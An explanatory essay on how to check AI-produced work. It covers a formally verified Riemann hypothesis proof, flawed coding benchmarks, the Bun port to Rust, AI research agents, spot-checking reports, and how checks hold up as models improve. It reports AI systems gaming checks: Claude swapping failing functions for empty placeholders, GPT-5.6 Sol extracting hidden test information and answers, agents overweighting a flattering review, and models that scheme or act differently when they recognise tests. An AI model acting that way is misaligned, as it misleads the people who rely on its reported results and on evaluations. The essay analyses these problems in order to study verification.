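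Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and nearly all are wrong. Suppose a reader gives a new one a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. By Bayes' rule, they need a check that passes at most about 1 in 100,000 false proofs to become 99% sure. To confirm a rate that low, the check would have to be run on about 300,000 false proofs without accepting any, and even that would be weak evidence that it could catch a proof written to exploit an unknown bug. The case for trusting the result therefore has to rest on how the checkers work, and a verified checker strengthens it most. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of "anything fishy" was approximately zero.

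### Claude's part in the checking

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude write programs and run commands. Claude had also helped to find the proof. If his page were the only record, a reader would have to trust Claude's report of the results.

But other people can repeat the checks without Claude. Sutherland published the export and its cryptographic hash, so anyone can download the file and confirm that it is the one he describes. They can also compile Alpöge's source and compare the hashes. Con-leche then runs in less than four minutes on a 64-thread machine, using about 50 GB of memory. If Claude had invented a result, the first person to run the same program on the same file would probably have noticed. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found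 no errors.

Repeating the check protects against false reports, damaged downloads and faulty machines, but not against a bug in the checker. Fifty runs of nanoda on one file will normally give the same answer, so they show little more about nanoda's correctness than one run does. A matching hash shows that two people have the same file, but that file could still contain a false proof. People who copied Sutherland's commands would also copy any mistake in them, though the commands are only a few lines long, so a careful reader can check them.

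Claude helped write the forerunner of con-leche, so a different concern is that a proof found with Claude might exploit a weakness in such code. A correctness proof covers con-leche's code whoever wrote it, provided people have read the theorem and checked its proof with something other than con-leche. A reader who prefers to avoid con-leche can use nanoda or Lean's own kernel. Both began as human work long before the Riemann hypothesis proof, but neither has a complete correctness proof. All three accepted Alpöge's library, so a false proof would have had to get past two checkers unconnected with Breitner's project and a third that has a proof of soundness.

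Readers can also repeat these checks later. If someone finds another kernel bug in 2030, people can fix it and check the 2026 export again.

### Credit, understanding and the prize

The checks don't show how much of the discovery was Claude's, because the file would be the same whoever had the ideas. The main evidence is Alpöge's own account, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used for an analogous problem, in which a polynomial that is zero many times over at the same points limits how many such points there can be. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero many times over. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude then proposed imitating the effect with a chain of transformations whose length grows like the square root of the length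 of a sum over primes. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end of the work.

His timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so part of the credit may belong outside Anthropic. The note omitted the version of Claude he used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Complete records of the conversations could help settle who suggested what, but a reader would still need some assurance that nobody had edited them.

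Alpöge does not claim to understand the whole proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics." Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a footnote in which he says his account of Claude's parts comes from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense." He and Claude drafted a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take one person about 20 working years.

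Tymoczko worried about a proof with a computer part that nobody could survey, but people understood the rest of the argument. Maier writes that nobody can explain the 2026 proof from end to end. This doesn't weaken the evidence that the theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true and whether the proof's methods will solve other problems. Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument a great deal, and he plans to write it up properly.

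The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a journal had accepted the proof immediately, the institute could not have considered awarding the prize before late 2028.

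## Claims that come without a proof

People can check the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude because the theorem has an exact statement and the file contains every step. Most AI-produced work has neither. Usually a program comes with tests, an experiment comes with data, and a report comes with a list of sources. Readers can still find evidence that meets the three conditions for an independent check, but it is usually weaker than a proof and covers only part of the claim.

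### Programs and their tests

A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. A pass is evidence that the program works on that input, and on other inputs to the extent that the program handles them the same way. A faulty test may reject a program that works or accept one that doesn't.

SWE-bench Verified, which AI developers long used to compare models, has both faults. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, a model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code without seeing the tests. The new code must pass tests that the old code failed and still pass those that the old code passed.

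OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six software engineers. The audit found that at least 59.4% had flaws that could make correct solutions fail. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required one particular implementation. For instance, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

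The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty.

These flaws make models look worse than they are, but they are no reason to doubt a pass. Wrongful passes matter more to someone deciding whether to accept a model's code. The research organization METR studied them in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests, and said whether they would accept them. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

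Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would still reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Suppose a model writes 100 changes and 60 pass the tests, and maintainers would merge 30 of those 60 and none of the 40 that failed. The tests have then accepted 30 of the 70 changes that were not good enough, a false-acceptance rate of about 43%. A pass raises the chance that a change is fit to merge only from 30% to 50%.

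Maintainers rejected some changes only for their style, which the tests do not measure. But according to The Decoder, many of the rejected changes did not fix the problem. METR also found that the tests had wrongly rejected a solution in only one of the 27 problems it checked for this error. The rate was far higher in OpenAI's audit, probably because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely.

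Each model had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. It does not conclude that models cannot write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share of wrongful passes may differ for models from late 2026.

Replacing the tests with better ones has proved difficult. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer set's tasks are broken. Some have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass. Human reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents. So even reviewers who can see the tests and a correct solution can disagree about whether the tests cover enough.

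### The Bun port

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a team of engineers would have needed a year. This is his own account, and he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

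The port added more than a million lines, too many for anyone to review in the usual way. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million comparisons, and on reviews by other copies of Claude. The tests were in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run on the new version without translation. Simon Willison, who writes about software and AI, points out that they could therefore show whether the port behaved as people expected Bun to. At first, 972 test files failed on the build servers. Two days later the number had fallen to 23, and by 14 May every test was passing on all six kinds of machine that Bun supports.

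This is better evidence than passing tests that a model wrote for its own program, because the tests existed before the port and Claude could not leave out the cases it found hard. But the agents kept revising the code until it passed, so any remaining errors would be ones the tests don't catch. The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, and Sumner had to change the instructions to stop this. A test can expose a placeholder only if it uses that function.

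The tests can miss bugs, as they did in the Zig version. Bun's developers ran them on every change, yet Sumner lists 13 bugs fixed in a single release, most of them memory-handling mistakes. One function failed to release about 6.5 kilobytes of memory on each call. A test that calls the function once and checks the result would pass, but a server that calls it a million times would lose about 6.5 gigabytes.

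The 3/n rule can't give a failure rate from a million passes, because the comparisons are not a random sample of the ways people use Bun. Developers write tests for the cases they think of and the bugs they have already run into.

Rust's compiler rejects ordinary Rust code that uses a piece of memory after releasing it, so code that passes this check is free of that fault in every run. The guarantee does not cover code labelled "unsafe," which the port still contains. One of the reviewing copies of Claude found this fault in code that had already compiled. The program passed a piece of memory to another library to close later, then released it immediately. The reviewer saw only the changed code and was told to assume it was wrong, which may have helped, but copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same errors.

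People who want more evidence can run the old and new versions on the same random inputs and compare the outputs, much as researchers did with CompCert and other compilers. They don't need a list of right answers, because any difference is worth investigating. If the outputs agree, the port behaves like the old version on those inputs, though both may be wrong.

### Experiments and analyses

Research code is harder to test because nobody knows the right output in advance. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that generated code can run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm.

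An AI agent might report that a new training method raises a model's accuracy from 71% to 74%. A reader with the raw data and the code can rerun the analysis, which would expose an invented or miscopied figure. But if the code is wrong, rerunning it will produce the same wrong figure. Another researcher who writes a new analysis from the report's description may find the mistake, for instance that the original code tested the model on questions from its training data.

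The difference may also be luck. If both methods have a true accuracy of 72.5%, and the agent tested each on its own 500 questions, a gap of at least 3 points would appear about 30% of the time. Repeating the analysis on the same data can't rule this out, so someone has to repeat the experiment with new questions. This also protects against the producer having made up the raw data. An experiment run entirely on computers is fairly easy to repeat, but another laboratory may need years to replicate a result about cells or patients.

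Even correct figures may not support the conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

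The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They also supplied code that reproduces every result in their papers. Kirgis and colleagues looked through this code and the records of calls to the model, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments.

The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the paper on tables, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy." In its own final review, the agent similarly wrote that six hand-designed statistics could not establish the conclusion.

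Six failures are weak evidence that no useful signal exists. Suppose there is one, but only one in 20 statistics of this kind would detect it. Six such statistics would all miss it about 74% of the time. A reader who starts out 50% sure that there is no signal should therefore be only about 58% sure after six failures. Rerunning the agent's code could confirm those failures, but it would add no further support for the agent's conclusion.

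The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less open to a different approach. However, another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted one of the questions and failed in almost all the same ways. The agents' automated reviewers also raised many of the same objections, but this is weaker evidence because a reviewer that rejects everything would have done so too, and the study included no good paper to test them on.

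The agents also had access to several outside reviewing tools, one of which recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this review too much weight and cited it in their final reports, even though the other reviews were much less favorable. A reader who saw only that review would have been misled, so a producer that reports one review should have to supply all of them.

### Long reports

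Someone who receives a long report may have time to check only a few of its claims. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much a reader learns if all the checked claims are true. Suppose a report makes n claims, f of which are false, and the reader checks b of them at random. The chance that the reader misses every false claim is

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims out of n.

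If a report makes 40 claims, 2 of them false, and a reader checks 5 at random, the chance that both false claims go unchecked and the report passes is 35/40 × 34/39, or about 76%. If the report makes 400 claims and 2 are false, the same 5 checks miss both about 97.5% of the time.

A report with no false claims always passes. If p is the reader's estimate, before the audit, that the report has no errors, Bayes' rule gives the estimate after a pass:

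p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The following figures are for a reader who starts at 50% and assumes that a faulty report contains exactly two false claims.

| Claims in the report | Chance that a faulty report passes 5 checks | Estimate that the report has no errors after a pass | Checks needed for a pass to give 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 7 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 53 |
| 400 | 97.5% | 51% | 267 |

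After five checks on the longest report, the reader has learned almost nothing about whether it is free of errors. To be 90% confident that it is, they would have to check about two thirds of the claims, however long the report is. A producer can therefore make a faulty report more likely to pass by padding it with true claims.

Bańka and Chudziak ran simulated audits on claims from two fact-checking datasets, and the results closely matched the formula. This mostly confirms the arithmetic, because the simulations chose claims at random and used known labels, as the formula assumes. The simulations did not include AI-written reports or checkers who make mistakes.

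A spot check that finds no errors is better evidence that few claims are false than that none are. If five checked claims are all true, a reader can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 45%. Ruling out an error rate above 5% with the same confidence takes about 59 true claims in a row, and this number hardly grows with the length of the report. That level of assurance may be enough for someone who wants general background, but a 400-claim report with a 5% error rate contains 20 false claims, and one of them might be the dose of a medicine.

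The more harm a mistake would do, the surer the reader needs to be before accepting a report. If accepting a faulty report would do nine times as much harm as accepting a good one would do good, the reader should accept a report only when the probability that it is correct is above 90%. By that standard, a pass on five checks would not justify accepting any of the reports in the table.

If a report's recommendation depends on ten of its claims, a reader who checks those ten will learn more about the recommendation than one who checks ten at random. The reader should choose the ten after the report is finished, without relying on the producer's list of key claims. The formula assumes errors are independent, but one wrong figure near the start of a report may make 30 later claims false. The reader is then more likely to find one of them.

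If the producer supplies enough material, a program can check some kinds of claim in full. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard record for each claim an agent makes, containing the claim, its source, who checked it, when and how they did so, and the result. The record for a quotation also includes the quoted words and a cryptographic hash of the source. A program can then fetch the source again, confirm that it hasn't changed and look for the words. Checking 400 quotations this way takes little more human time than checking five.

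The record does not show that the source is right, because a producer that controls a website could put a false statement there and quote it accurately. An accurate quotation also does not always support the conclusion drawn from it. Kadaboina's format allows a language model to judge steps of reasoning, but a second run may then give a different verdict. In a medical report, such records could show that the agent copied a laboratory value correctly, but not that its diagnosis is right.

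### How the work was done

Claims such as "I ran the tests" and "the model discovered this" are about past events, and the finished work rarely shows whether they happened. Readers can often just run the tests again, but they may need to know how the work was done to decide who deserves credit, whether an agent followed its instructions, or how well a model will do on its next task.

A log of the work should come from a system that the producer can't edit, such as a server that runs the tests itself and records the results. The server can also include in each entry a hash of the previous one and regularly publish the latest hash. Altering an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who kept a published hash can detect the change. This method can't detect an entry that was false from the start or an event that the server never recorded.

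Outside witnesses can also help. Kirgis and colleagues could describe how their agents worked because they ran the agents and kept the records. They published most of the records, but withheld the detailed logs for one of the two questions because the human researchers' paper was not yet public. For that question, readers have to rely on the team's account.

Even a complete log may not show why an agent succeeded. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a problem's identifier and a few words of its description, and the model reproduced the exact fix a person had written years earlier. For a user who only wants working code, a remembered fix is as good as a new one. But developers use benchmark scores to predict how models will do on problems nobody has solved yet, and a remembered answer is poor evidence for that.

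Agents can also come across answers while they work, for example by searching the web. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) tested how much this can affect a score by giving three models the same 135 questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent had only the sources that the test intended. The second added a source that contained the right answer, and the third replaced that source with a similar one that contained a wrong answer.

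| Model | Intended sources only | Right answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The wrong answer is an important control, because an extra source might change an agent's behavior whatever it contained. The agents did 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points better with the right answer than with the wrong one, so their success depended on the answer itself. One question asked who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais' second film. The agent got it wrong with only the intended sources. It correctly named Alain Robbe-Grillet when the right answer was added, and gave a different name when that name was added instead. The added answers also hid a difference between models. The larger Qwen model led by 5 points with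 the intended sources, but had no lead when both models could find the answer.

Reading the log would not always reveal this. Luo and Peng tried a simple detector that looks for a single source containing both the question and the agent's answer. It worked well when they put the answer in one source but failed when they split it between two sources that the agent had to combine.

The researchers planted the answers on purpose, so the study does not show how often agents find them in ordinary tests. The models were also small and old by the standards of 2026. But the method could apply to any model if someone can rerun the same task with and without the suspected source.

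A dispute over a scientific discovery raises the same questions. Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (enzymes speed up chemical reactions in living things). The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

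Laboratory experiments can show whether the enzymes work as described, but they cannot show who had the idea, just as checking the Riemann hypothesis proof cannot show who came up with it. Anthropic's claim and the group's could both be true, since "helped discover" leaves open how much Claude contributed. Dated laboratory notes could show what the group already knew, and complete transcripts could show what the group told Claude and when. Each side has an interest in the outcome, so the best records would be ones an outsider held at the time, such as a manuscript a journal had already received.

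Transcripts would still not show whether Claude could have made the discovery without the group's findings. Someone could test this by giving the same version of Claude the same task several times without those findings. If it reached the same result, that would support Anthropic's account, unless the model had already learned the findings in training. If it failed every time, the findings probably mattered, though a few failures would not prove that it could never have succeeded without them.

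For each kind of claim, independent evidence would have to contain the following:

| Claim | What the evidence must contain | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "This program works" | Results of tests that the producer did not write or choose, with a clear account of what they cover. For other inputs, a proof or a comparison with a trusted program | Behavior that the tests miss, and qualities such as readable code that they don't measure |
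| "The experiment shows this" | Raw data, code that produces the reported figures, and a repeat by other people with new data | Whether the conclusion follows from the figures, which takes someone who knows the subject to judge |
| "This report is accurate" | A source for every claim, and checks on claims that the reader chose after the report was finished | Errors among the unchecked claims, and sources that are themselves wrong |
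| "I ran the tests" | A log from a system that the producer can't edit, or the word of an outside witness | Anything that the log or the witness missed |
| "The model discovered this" | Dated records of what people already knew and what they told the model, and repeated attempts without that information | How to divide the credit, and what the model had already learned in training |

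## What happens to each approach as models improve

Even if an approach to accepting AI-produced work is safe with today's models, it may not be safe with later ones. Better models make fewer mistakes, so people have more reason to trust them. But their remaining mistakes may be harder to notice, and better models can find flaws in the checks people rely on.

### The argument for verification

The argument that checks will keep working goes like this:

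1. A sound check limits the chance of accepting a false claim, and the limit holds for every producer.
2. When models improve, the producer changes but the check stays the same.
3. A pass will therefore be as strong evidence about a future model's work as it is about today's.

Checking a factorization by multiplying the factors is the clearest case of verification that stays reliable as models improve. A future model might be far more persuasive than today's models, but it couldn't find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is a prime, because none exist.

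Most checkers are complicated enough to have bugs. In 2026, models helped people find several in Lean's kernel, and they were helping to find flaws in other software too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious security flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find such flaws by itself. A checker whose bugs no model could exploit in 2024 might therefore accept a false proof from a model in 2026, even if its code hasn't changed.

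The same ability can make checkers stronger as well as weaker, because maintainers can fix a flaw once someone discloses it, and a kernel of 8,000 lines has a limited number of bugs. Breitner also mentions a project to change Lean's logic so that checkers are easier to write. He passes on a rumor that AI has completed the missing theory behind lean4lean, though nobody has published the result.

Some checks are sound only against producers with limited computing power. In Freivalds' check on a matrix product, for example, the producer could compute the zeros and ones from a hash of the matrices, as in the Fiat–Shamir technique, instead of waiting for the reader to toss coins. A dishonest producer could then try wrong products until the hash gave numbers that missed the error. This would take about a million attempts with 20 rounds, which is easy for a computer, but about 3 × 10³⁸ with 128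 rounds, or about 10²² years at a billion attempts per second.

Faster computers alone won't make that search feasible, but someone might discover a weakness in the hash function that makes it much shorter. Better models make such a discovery more likely. Readers who toss their own coins after receiving the product avoid this risk.

### Training against a check

Developers also use checks to train models, and this can change which mistakes the models make. Suppose they reward a model whenever its sorting program passes tests that check only whether the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass every test.

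Before training, most of the model's wrong programs might leave some numbers out of order, so the tests might accept only 1% of them. But training rewards the empty list as much as a correct sort. If the model learns to write programs that always return it, the same tests will accept 100% of its wrong programs.

A better specification would also require the output to contain the same items as the input. If the model had to prove that its program met this specification for every input, training could reward only programs that sort correctly. These programs might still be slow or hard to read, because the specification doesn't cover those qualities.

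Models do exploit tests. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it sometimes submitted code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The evaluation doesn't show whether training against tests caused this behavior.

The argument for verification therefore holds for a sound check of the right specification, but not for a check that happens to catch most of the mistakes models make today.

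### The argument for trust

The argument for trust is that checking may eventually stop being worthwhile. Errors become rarer as models improve, but each check still takes time and sometimes goes wrong. Few people redo a pocket calculator's multiplication by hand, and those who did would make more mistakes than the calculator.

Suppose a review costs $50 and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $1,000. If 10% of the work is wrong, a review prevents $80 in losses on average, which is more than it costs. If 1% is wrong, it prevents only $8. The review stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 6.25%. But if an error costs $1 million, a review prevents $800 in losses on average even when only 0.1% of the work is wrong. Trusting the model is therefore much easier to justify for a restaurant menu than for the design of a bridge.

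Reviewers also reject correct work by mistake, and this matters more as errors become rarer. If 10 out of 10,000 pieces of work are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors but rejects 5% of correct work will catch 8 errors and reject about 500 correct pieces. About 98% of the rejections will be mistaken.

Even good reviewers sometimes raise incorrect objections. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. On average, 92.3% of the points raised by a paper's top-rated human reviewer were factually correct. The three AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower, although the problems they raised were more significant.

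The calculator comparison leaves out much of why people trust calculators. A calculator performs a few exactly defined operations the same way every time, and users can easily expose a mistake by working out the answer another way. Engineers can also prove that its circuits are correct. So people who trust a calculator rely partly on checks others have already done. A language model accepts almost any request, and nobody has written a specification for most of its answers.

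The comparison could still apply to a fixed version of a model that does one narrow task, such as copying dates from invoices. A company could grade thousands of the model's answers and then decide that further checks weren't worth the cost.

People expect calculators to be wrong far less often than once in 1,000 calculations. At that rate, 1,000 calculations would have a 63% chance of including at least one error. Errors accumulate in mathematics too, because mathematicians build on each other's results. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers, 99 of them correct, and argues that each theorem would remain uncertain until someone verified it. A mathematician who used results from 20 of those papers, chosen at random, would have a 20% chance of including the faulty one. The paper contrasts this system with one that produces only ten papers a year but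 supplies a formally verified proof with each.

### Track records for models that keep changing

The rarer a model's errors are, the longer it takes to measure them. If each task takes an hour to grade, the 3,000 error-free tasks needed to show a failure rate below 0.1% would take 11 people about seven weeks. Showing a rate below 0.01% in the same time would take more than 100 people.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. If graders took seven weeks to evaluate the leading model, another would often have replaced it by the time they finished.

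Users can keep an older model when a new one is released, so the work of measuring the older one isn't necessarily wasted. But they then miss the improvements that were supposed to make checking unnecessary. The older model's record is also some evidence of how the new one will perform, though the new one may fail at tasks the older one handled well.

A few impressive results are not enough to show that a model is reliable. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* and found no confirmed substantive error in the main results, though some of the checking was incomplete. Even if all ten results are right and we treat them as independent trials, a failure rate of up to 26% would still be plausible. OpenAI also chose which results to publish, so they are not a random sample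 of its models' work. The audit concludes that knowing a proof's source cannot replace examining its content.

### Deciding what counts as success

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR estimates a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon, for example, completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its estimate depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating.

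| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. Excluding the cheating also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

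The same problem affects estimates of reliability. If a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30, its success rate could be 50%, 62.5% or 70%, depending on whether testers count the cheating as failure, exclude those tasks or count it as success. Someone who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, but testers can only do that when they notice it. If better models hide their cheating more successfully, their measured reliability will rise even if their honest work doesn't improve.

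METR raised a similar concern about other kinds of bad behavior. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported them. If future models showed far fewer such faults, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record cannot rule this out, because a model that misbehaves only when nobody will notice would also have one.

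Readers who rely on such tests also depend on how the testers work. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Models that recognize tests

A test record is a poor guide to ordinary use if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes work with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, or secretly pursue goals that conflict with what people want from them. After the training, the share of tests in which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. But its reasoning also referred more often to the possibility of being tested, which may explain part of the fall. When researchers added such references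 to models' reasoning or removed them, the rate of covert actions changed.

Newer models seem better at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to read records of conversations and tasks and say whether each came from a test or from real use. Its main measure is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

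This shows what models can do when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites one evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 explicitly mentioned being tested about 9% of the time. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length. These figures may not be comparable, because the tests were different. They may also be too low, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

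Recognizing a test doesn't always change a model's behavior much. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of reasoning models with publicly available weights, in which adding or removing explicit mentions of a test had at most a small effect on their answers. A model may also misjudge what the testers want. OpenAI describes how a model could recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that it would be rewarded for following all instructions, including dangerous ones. It would then behave worse in the test than in ordinary use.

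The evidence is therefore mixed, but the problem is serious enough to stop some assessments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated. In a September 2026 note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

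A sound check of finished work remains reliable even when the model knows about it. For example, a model may know that Lean will check its proof, but it still has to supply a valid one.

### Rarer but more convincing mistakes

Mathematicians have often judged a proof partly by how well it is written. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that people who were bad at mathematics usually wrote it badly too, for example by emphasizing the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. He warned that AI-generated arguments will look convincing whether they are right or wrong, and that people may accept wrong ones because they look rigorous.

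A better model could make fewer errors while reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose the share of a model's work that is wrong falls from 10% to 0.1%, but the share of wrong work that reviewers accept rises from 20% to 80%. For simplicity, suppose also that they accept all correct work.

| For 10,000 pieces of work | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pieces | 1,000 | 10 |
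| Wrong pieces that reviewers accept | 200 | 8 |
| Correct pieces, all accepted | 9,000 | 9,990 |
| Share of accepted work that is wrong | 2.2% | 0.08% |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 5 | 1.25 |

A supporter of trusting the model can point out that accepted work is now wrong about 27 times less often. Reviewing the later model's work only lowers the share that is wrong from 0.1% to 0.08%, which may not be worth the reviewers' time.

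A supporter of verification can reply that readers now depend almost entirely on the 0.1% estimate. If the later model is wrong 5% of the time on an unfamiliar kind of task, about 4% of the work that reviewers accept will be wrong. If reviewers still accepted only 20% of wrong work, that figure would be about 1%, and with a sound check it would be zero.

The reviews also show little sign that the estimate is wrong. Reviewers reject only 2 of the later model's 10,000 pieces, so counting only rejections as errors would give an error rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. If the later model produces 100 times as much work, reviewers will accept 800 wrong pieces instead of 200.

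Both supporters are right about the numbers. Skipping the review is reasonable if the 0.1% estimate comes from thousands of similar tasks and an error does little harm. A new task, or one where an error could be disastrous, needs a better check than this review. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured a rise from 20% to 80%.

Better models may also help reviewers catch more errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The two best AI reviewing systems caught between 61% and 81% of them, while two weaker ones caught less than 3%. These rates, like those from other tests with planted errors, may not hold for mistakes a model makes itself.

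### Whether checking stays easier than producing

People who hope to verify AI-produced work often assume that checking work is easier than producing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), supports this with examples such as a Sudoku, which may take a long time to solve but only a moment to check. He also gives exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy would take years, though anyone can propose it.

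People can sometimes make checking easier by doing work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. The tests have to be good, though, and the flaws in SWE-bench Verified show how hard it can be to write good ones.

John Wentworth argued in 2022 that checking a solution is not generally easier than producing one. He thought people believed otherwise because they were thinking of problems in the class NP, which computer scientists define as problems whose correct solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops.

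A reader can respond to Wentworth's concern as they can to Rice's theorem, by refusing any program that arrives without a proof. The concern is harder to answer when a producer tries to hide a flaw, because the producer can concentrate on that one flaw while a reviewer has to search the whole program.

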